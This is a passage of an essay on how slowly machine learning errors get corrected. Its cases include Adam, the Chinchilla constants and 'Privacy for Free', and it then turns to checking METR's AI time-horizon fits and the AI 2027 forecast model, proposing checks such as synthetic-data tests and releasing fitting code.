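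| Film-review record of 97.42% | 2019 | — | 2022 | 3 years | 2022 | — |
| "Privacy for Free" | Jun 2022 | Jul 2022 | Sep 2022 | 4 months | — | — |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a demonstration. For Adam, the 2017 thesis found mistakes in the proof, but only the counterexample showed that the theorem was false. The counterexample became public a few months before the 2018 conference because ICLR posts papers online during review. For Kaplan's law, Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the advice was wrong, but no one showed convincingly why until two years later.

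A short lag doesn't mean that the correction reached many people. Doc2Vec has one of the shortest lags in the table, but the demonstration was in a footnote, and the paper went on to receive nearly 14,000 citations. Many Hugging Face users, by contrast, got the fix for BERT's optimizer before anyone had published evidence that they needed it.

Of the three dated fixes, one is a correction to the AMSGrad paper by its own authors, and the other two are changes to code. Libraries have maintainers and users who complain, which published papers usually lack.

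The table is a poor guide to how long a typical error lasts because it omits errors that nobody has found. Recent papers can only contribute short lags, since a mistake published in 2024 that takes seven years to find will not turn up until 2031. Famous papers also get more scrutiny, while a paper with thirty citations may never have a reader who checks the proof. The average lag over all errors is probably longer than the average in the table.

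### Why correction is slow

Some errors go uncorrected for a long time because nobody notices them, and no rule about errata would directly shorten that delay. In other cases someone noticed the error but the news didn't spread, as with the averaging error in gradient accumulation and the missing division in CBOW. These delays are easier to blame on the way the field publishes.

One reason is that pointing out an error brings little reward. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new optimizer had seemed better than the standard one because its developers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, saying that the research community wouldn't value one. *MLRC 2026*, a NeurIPS blog post about a new track for reproducibility papers, similarly says that a field that rewards novelty tends to overlook such studies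 because they propose no new design and beat no records.

The table fits this explanation, although the sample is far too small to prove it. The counterexample to Adam came with a replacement optimizer, and the correction to the best-of-n formula came with a new estimator. Both appeared at major conferences. The Chinchilla replication offered only better constants for an existing scaling law, and seems to have remained a preprint.

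Reviewers can be another obstacle. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, many don't care about the criticized paper and so find a refutation uninteresting, while a few have ties to the paper and resist the refutation. Critics who publish elsewhere lose visibility; the Distill article, for example, has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticizes. Blogs and social media are faster, but an author's follower count can matter more there than the argument. The original paper still has the authority of peer review, so its authors can wait until people lose interest.

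Public comments at conferences have little effect either. Schaeffer argued in one that an ICLR 2025 submission had deliberately left out contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected the submission, but the conference overruled the area chair and gave the paper a Spotlight. This account comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who acknowledge that their anecdotes probably have another side. They see this as part of the problem, because outsiders can't tell who is right without an independent review.

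Delays in correcting mistakes can do harm. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning that examined more than 16 prominent publications, some of them six years old. It concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their papers had reported.

### What the rules allow

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the largest conferences lack a way to attach errata and can't compel authors to withdraw a paper. The rules in force in late 2026 mostly support this.

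| Venue | Correcting a published paper | Withdrawing or retracting it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Minor changes for a short time after the conference | Organizers can revoke publication for ethics violations or failure to present |
| ICML | Possible with the volume editor's permission | Authors' stated duty to correct or retract covers only errors found before publication |
| ICLR | No procedure in the author guidelines | Authors can withdraw only until the decision |
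| TMLR | Possible with the editors' approval, and the changes are listed in the paper | Editors can retract for honest error |

The NeurIPS main-track handbook lets the organizers revoke a paper's publication if none of its authors presents it, but has no such provision for a paper with a false theorem. A separate NeurIPS policy, *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024), deals with misconduct such as collusion and deliberate falsification, so an honest mistake wouldn't violate it. Its listed sanctions range from a warning to a permanent ban, and none of them involves correcting the paper.

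ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says that authors who discover a significant error must promptly tell the program chairs and either correct or retract the paper. This duty ends when the final version comes out. After that, a mistake in a PDF can be fixed if the volume's editor agrees, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of PMLR, which publishes ICML's proceedings. Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore slightly too pessimistic about ICML. Still, someone has to ask for the fix, and the page doesn't mention telling readers that the paper has changed.

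Anyone with an account can comment publicly on an ICLR submission, under their own name. For the 2027 conference, the discussion ran for two weeks, from October 29 to November 11, 2026. That is long enough to object to an obvious mistake, but every lag in the table is at least four months.

Some publishers refuse corrections on principle. *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020) quotes a statement from the engineering publisher IEEE, which describes conference proceedings as a "snapshot" of what authors presented that must stay as it is. Each conference's proceedings are a separate publication, so there is no later issue in which to print a correction. IEEE will correct a misspelled name in its database, but it edits a PDF only if the file is unreadable. Authors can correct a mistake in a new paper.

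The journal TMLR shows that machine learning could correct published papers better. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow editors to retract a paper for wrong findings, even if the error was honest, and they attach a notice to the paper's page. For smaller corrections, authors list significant changes in a section called "Post-Publication Changes". The editors also post a public comment describing the changes, and the earlier versions stay visible. TMLR does this on OpenReview, which conferences also use for reviewing, so the software is not the main obstacle. The difference is that TMLR's editors-in-chief serve for up to five years and remain responsible for what they have published, while conferences usually appoint new program chairs every year.

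### "Privacy for Free"

Conferences can also award prizes to work that experts soon dispute. Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one, so that models train faster. In June 2022, *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) argued that it also protects the personal data in the original set as a side benefit. The paper supported this with a theoretical analysis of one condensation technique and with tests of membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022.

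Vitaly Feldman, a privacy researcher, criticized the theory on Twitter in July, and Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) published a full reply, *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, on September 29. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary of the reply, statistical tests gave no evidence that condensation was more private than a naive baseline, and a standard method from 2016, which adds random noise to the gradients during training, did better. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr also warned that privacy failures are hard to detect and can be catastrophic when someone attacks a real system.

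The objection to the theory was that one of the proof's assumptions is stronger than its conclusion. Such a proof can be valid but useless, because anyone who could verify the assumption would already know something stronger than the conclusion. It is like proving that a number is below 10 by assuming that it is below 5.

Dong and colleagues don't seem to have published an answer. The proceedings still carry the original abstract, which presents condensation as better than earlier ways of generating private data. Some later papers on condensed data treat the privacy guarantee as refuted, while others still cite the paper as evidence that such methods can improve privacy. The reply is a preprint, and a reader who finds only the prizewinning paper has no particular reason to look for it.

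This correction was about as fast as one could hope for. A recent award had drawn attention to the paper, and the critics were specialists who could test its claims within weeks. Even so, they had no official way to attach their reply to the paper.

### The case for a critiques track

Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025. They want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each to have a "Refutations and Critiques" track, probably starting with a pilot. Submissions would go through peer review on the conference's normal schedule. The criticized paper's authors would be invited to take part, and the conference would link each accepted critique to that paper, much as a journal links an erratum.

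They chose the name because a reproducible result can still be misleading. With the best-of-n formula, for example, anyone who reruns the original calculations will get the same wrong distances.

They cite the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks as a precedent. NeurIPS created it because the main track gave people too little incentive to work on data and its review criteria didn't suit such papers.

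The main conference tracks accept critiques, and the 2021 study of reinforcement learning won an award. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques are harder to get through review than other papers. They offer anecdotes rather than acceptance rates, so it is difficult to say how much harder.

A more serious worry is that the track would attract trivial or hostile submissions, perhaps as part of a campaign against a well-known researcher. Schaeffer and colleagues would have reviewers reject papers that only dispute credit or minor details. A critique would have to address a central claim, matter to the wider field and avoid attacking people. The researchers it criticizes could respond. These rules should stop the worst submissions, but requiring critiques to matter to the wider field could also exclude corrections to obscure papers, which already get the least scrutiny.

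Critiques can also be wrong, like the first version of the critique of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict standards and several rounds of discussion with the original authors. That would probably catch many mistakes, but it would slow reviewing.

They don't list the extra work for reviewers among the objections, although they complain elsewhere that qualified reviewers are scarce. Each critique would need reviewers who understand both papers and can check a proof or rerun an experiment, and conferences already struggle to find such reviewers. The number of critiques need not be a problem. If one submission in a hundred had been a critique, NeurIPS would have received about 270 in 2025.

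Schaeffer and colleagues would also be among the first to benefit from such a track. Several of them have written critiques, including some that the proposal uses as examples, and alongside the proposal they released a new critique of a paper that ICLR had chosen for a talk in 2025. Their interest is no reason to reject the idea, but a pilot would give better evidence than their examples do.

### What conferences had adopted by late 2026

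None of the three conferences appears to have created the track that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. NeurIPS came closest in 2026, when it adopted the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, as an official track on a trial basis. The organizers say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. Accepted papers get a place at the December conference in Sydney alongside the main program.

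NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that TMLR accept a paper first, and the paper belongs to TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. TMLR therefore does most of the reviewing, which helps with the shortage of reviewers. But the call doesn't mention linking a study to the paper it tests, or giving that paper's authors a special role in the review. It also covers only studies of work published since 2025. Every result in the table of dates is older, so a paper that reproduced or refuted one would be out of scope.

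The NeurIPS main track also has a new "Negative Results" category, for papers whose main contribution is to explain why something didn't work. NeurIPS expects the bar for these papers to be high, according to its handbook. ICML invites position papers, which can argue that a line of research has gone wrong, but it handles them separately from the main track.

Volunteers have tried a faster approach with AI agents. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to pick a paper from that year's conference, have a coding agent test its claims one at a time, and publish a log of the experiments and failures. The project ran from July 15 to August 2, and an automated judge checked the logs. The first 750 people to join could each request \$20 in computing credit, for a total of up to \$15,000.

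Checking papers within weeks of a conference could shorten the time it takes to correct errors in code and results that don't reproduce. It would help less with false theorems, since experiments can agree with a false theorem, as Kingma and Ba's did.

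## Which checks alignment research should require

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Many of its arguments depend on a few fits and theorems, and much of the work appears on forums or laboratories' own websites, which don't require peer review. Governments, companies and campaigners may act on a result within months, but researchers took two or three years to show that Adam's theorem and the Chinchilla constants were wrong.

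One influential graph has all of these problems. The research non-profit METR estimates how long a software task each AI system can complete, and plots the estimates against the systems' release dates. The estimates have grown exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the graph helped prompt calls for slower AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) links the graph to radical changes of strategy by chief executives, although the graph doesn't measure how many jobs AI could do. METR posts new estimates on its website, and much of the criticism has appeared on Substack and the forums LessWrong and the EA Forum.

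### How METR fits its trend

METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a human time, usually the geometric mean of the times that skilled professionals needed when they succeeded. For 29 percent of the tasks, an expert's figure takes its place. Each AI system tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve for its probability of success on a task with human time $t$:

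$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The constant $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. The constant $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so $\beta$ is about 0.6. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

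In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) explained a mistake in the first step. The program was supposed to find the constants that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$, which made every curve too shallow. Statisticians often add such a penalty on purpose, which they call regularization, but here it biased the result.

The bias was worst for the most capable systems because the suite has few tasks that are hard for them. Suppose the data fix the success rate at 80 percent for one-hour tasks but barely constrain it for longer ones. The curve then falls to 50 percent at 10.1 hours if its slope $\beta$ is 0.60, and at 12.4 hours if $\beta$ is 0.55. Making the slope 8 percent shallower therefore raises the horizon by 23 percent.

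METR removed the penalty on March 3, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. The penalty seems to date from the first version of the analysis in March 2025, so it went uncorrected for about a year. In that first version, METR had varied the strength of the penalty and found the trend hardly changed. But no model's horizon was then close to the length of the longest tasks, where the penalty distorts estimates most.

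METR was open about the mistake. It lists the correction in the dated changes on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and alongside new research in a progress report (METR, 2026). The software company MindStudio still misreported it in a blog post, saying that the penalty had made the horizons too low and that a curve with the same slope for every model would raise them by around 35 percent. According to METR's note, both changes lower the horizons of the strongest models.

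Other choices in the fit matter as much as the penalty did. The table shows how the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 changes when METR varies one choice at a time.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min, very uncertain |
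| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |

In the second row, oddly, a better record on easy tasks lowers the model's score, because the fit heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A failure that the curve gave a probability of 0.001 lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, while a failure at even odds lowers it by 0.69. A few careless failures on trivial tasks are therefore enough to flatten the curve, which moves the point where it crosses 50 percent to longer tasks. Anyone could have found this by improving the model's results in the data and checking that the score didn't fall.

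To estimate the effect of noise, METR added noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The method is rough, and when METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150 percent. The noise is large, since 20 percent of individual attempts differ from a task's true length by more than a factor of three.

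Most of these results fall inside METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The intervals mainly reflect the small number of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was wrong. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from people who completed them.

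The revision also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20 percent faster progress, but a 21 percent shorter doubling time means a 26 percent higher growth rate. At the new rate, the horizon grows 6.9-fold in a year instead of 4.6-fold.

A mistake in the doubling time usually harms forecasts more than a mistake in the horizons. If horizons double every 131 days, overestimating them by 25 percent makes a forecast wrong by 42 days, however far ahead the forecast goes. The error from a wrong doubling time grows as the forecast goes further ahead. Going from 12 hours to a month of work (167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings, which is 497 days at the new rate and 628 days at the old one.

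### What outsiders found in METR's data

METR releases its analysis code and raw results, so other people can repeat the fit without recovering data from a figure. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian did so in October 2026. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold.

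On tasks held out of the fit, their estimates were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method by all 12 of their measures. The largest changes were for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values lie outside METR's 95 percent intervals. They also tested the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. If the attempts were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83 percent, so eight attempts give METR much less information than eight independent trials would.

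Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, came to a similar conclusion in November after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler had AI write nearly all the code, which suggests that refits like this are getting easier. The public data aren't enough to show whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, so that possible bias remains untested.

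Agreement about the past doesn't settle the forecast, though. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the revised data about equally well, but the curves' predictions diverge sharply. A precise estimate of the doubling time therefore helps with forecasting only to the extent that the doubling time stays the same.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project made a different assumption. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a model of when AI would reach the level of a "superhuman coder". Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. One version of the model depends on METR's work, because it starts from METR's 80% horizon, which was then 15 minutes, and estimates when the horizon will pass a chosen threshold. The model treated the 15 minutes as exact, even though METR's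 intervals were wide.

The forecasters put roughly 40 percent probability on a curve in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 45\,(1-0.9^n) \text{ months}.$$

This is less than 45 months for every $n$, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. The table gives the months needed to reach one forecaster's threshold of 250 hours, about a month and a half of work. It leaves out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

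| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 29 | 45 |
| 7.5 minutes | 31 | 49 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 206 |

Replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds makes the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter, but the accelerating curve reaches the threshold only 15 months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay is more than 13 years. The forecast therefore depends far more on the assumed curve than on METR's measurement. Changing the 10 percent to 5 percent also moves the first entry from 29 months to 36.

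A computational physicist pointed out the problem in June 2025, in a critique based on the project's public code. The critic also ran the model backwards. It implied that help from AI had made AI research about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the figure at 3 to 30 percent. The critic then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. The curves nearly matched on past data, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

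The other version of the model, which the project preferred, came with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks. Reading the code also showed that the simulation never used this fit. It used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, and one forecaster's most likely date was well outside the fit's 80 percent interval. The forecasters replied that the fit had informed their judgment. A widely shared graph of the forecast also hadn't come from the model, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed that it didn't represent the model. The critic apologized for wrongly saying that the write-up had left out a number that was in one of its tables.

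The AI Futures Project paid the critic $500, promised to fix most of the mistakes and defended its main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. An accelerating curve is easier to defend when used only up to the threshold, and the forecasters argued for it by saying that going from week-long to year-long tasks may take few new skills. The critic considered this argument weak, and nobody had measured whether the claim was true. The project first said that the criticisms would not significantly move its median forecast, but later edited its reply to say a significant change was plausible.

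Lifland had revised the model shortly before the critique came out. The new version allowed for uncertainty in the 10 percent and moved Lifland's forecasts back by about two years, so that change can't be credited to the critique. Still, the correction lag was under three months, shorter than any in the earlier table of dates. Public code, a famous result and forecasters who answered questions all helped speed up the correction.

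### Matching the check to the result

Both of these cases are forecasts. The best-documented case of a mistaken derivation in alignment research is the best-of-n formula. The table matches the main checks to these errors and to errors in the wider field of machine learning. Its estimates of effort are rough and assume the checker already knows the subject.

| Check | Cost | Errors it would probably have caught |
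|---|---|---|
| Print the conditions beside the formula | Minutes | Best-of-n formula applied to short or tied answers |
| Compute a small or extreme case exactly | Minutes to an hour | Best-of-n formula; AI 2027's accelerating curve |
| Run a synthetic-data test | A few hours | METR's penalty; the parabola method's bias |
| Release the raw points and fitting code | A day or two | Chinchilla constants; AI 2027's unused fit |
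| Have a second person derive the result | Half a day to a week | Adam's sign mistake |
| Run an AI checker | Under a dollar, plus about an hour for the flags | Some errors in algebra |
| Write a formal proof | Days to months | Adam's sign mistake; SAM's missing condition |

The first three checks take little enough work to require for every formula or fit, even in a forum post. Conditions help only if readers can tell whether they hold, and readers couldn't tell this for Hilton and Gao's condition for the best-of-n formula. METR gives a clearer condition next to its graph, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

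A synthetic-data test of METR's program would give tasks of the real lengths success rates that lie exactly on a curve with a known horizon. Fitting without the penalty recovers that horizon, but adding the penalty makes the slope too shallow and overestimates a 12-hour horizon. A test with only a weak model's short horizon could have missed this problem, so the test should include horizons close to the lengths of the longest tasks.

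Releasing data and code matters most for fits, because it makes later checks possible. Outsiders who checked METR's graph and *AI 2027* started from files the original teams had published, so they didn't have to ask permission.

A second derivation is worth the time once other people start to build on a result. Like a second version of a program, it should start from the definitions, not from the first attempt. METR made a similar comparison when it moved to Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, by running five models on the same tasks in both the old system and the new. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes are within the margin of error, but GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly better in the old system, so the choice of software has some effect on the results.

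An AI checker is worth running because it costs little, but it would have been a poor substitute for the other checks here. A checker given only METR's formula would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in how the program fitted it. Neither a checker nor a proof assistant could have determined whether each doubling really takes 10 percent less time. Formal proofs make sense only for the few theorems that many other results use, and only after someone has searched for a counterexample.

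Who checks a result should depend on how many other results rely on it. An author can't know that a footnote will become a standard formula, as happened with best-of-n. Anyone who reuses a constant or an equation should therefore test it on one case first, and anyone who bases a costly decision on a fit should first pay for an independent refit. A few days of a statistician's time is cheap compared with a large training run or a new regulation.

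Some alignment researchers already invite this kind of work or pay for it, as the AI Futures Project did. A standing bounty with published terms would be more dependable, because critics would know before they started that weeks of reading might earn them something. Nguyen and Fithian propose the smaller reform of publishing time horizons with graphs of how well human time predicts difficulty at each task length. METR could add these graphs easily, because it already has the data to draw them.

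### When outsiders can't see the data

Researchers sometimes can't release everything. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. The precaution matters because leaving out the 34 public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40 percent. Nearly all of the model's improvement on public tasks over its predecessor came from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Outsiders can repeat the fit but can't inspect most of the tasks to judge whether the scoring is fair.

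Research inside AI companies is even harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects how much time is left to solve alignment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports one figure that was released, a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark progress, with the caution that its cause is uncertain. The figure is a ratio of fitted slopes, so it could depend on where the fit places the break and which models it includes.

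METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust. Without revealing any secrets, the assessor could also publish the fitting code with a synthetic dataset of the same size and shape, so that outsiders could test the method, and a second team could repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality agreement and publish only whether it got the same answer.

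### Objections to requiring checks

Alignment research is urgent, but quick checks would hardly slow it down. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people review suspicious runs by hand, so an afternoon spent testing the fitting program would add little delay. Formal proofs and full replications take longer, and if they had to come before publication, useful warnings could arrive too late. The AI Futures Project similarly defended publishing an imperfect model on the grounds that it lets others criticize and improve it, and the speed of the critique supports this. The slower checks can come after publication, as long as the first version lists the ones nobody has done yet.

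Most of the errors found so far did not change the practical conclusion. People still train models with Adam, best-of-n still moves less far from the reference policy than reinforcement learning does, and METR's trend held up in every reanalysis described here. But nobody could know this before checking, and Kaplan's law is an exception, since its errors affected how companies used their compute. A conclusion can also be reliable enough for one use but not for another. The doubling time of METR's horizons is fairly robust, so a forecast that uses only the trend needs little correction. A rule for models with horizons above 10 hours would be much more fragile, since Opus 4.6 would be covered if its horizon were estimated at 12 hours and exempt if it were estimated at 9.

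The most serious objection is that wrong assumptions may do more damage than wrong algebra. METR's penalty changed horizons by up to 20 percent. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios combine errors in the extrapolation with differences between the tasks, so they don't measure a mistake in METR's estimates, but they are far larger than any correction to the fit.

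Checking the mathematics can take attention away from whether a study's assumptions hold. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a time horizon to mean what people take it to mean, and they assume the first three, including that the tasks resemble real work. A group with a spare week might learn more from testing an AI system on the group's own projects than from refitting METR's curve.

But the two kinds of checking overlap more than the objection suggests. The problem with *AI 2027*'s curve was an assumption, and trying an extreme starting value was enough to expose it. METR's list of alternative analyses shows how much each assumption changes the answer, so researchers can see where better data would help most. Getting better data on long tasks probably means paying more people to complete them, because 26 of METR's 31 longest tasks still rely on estimates of how long a person would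 take.
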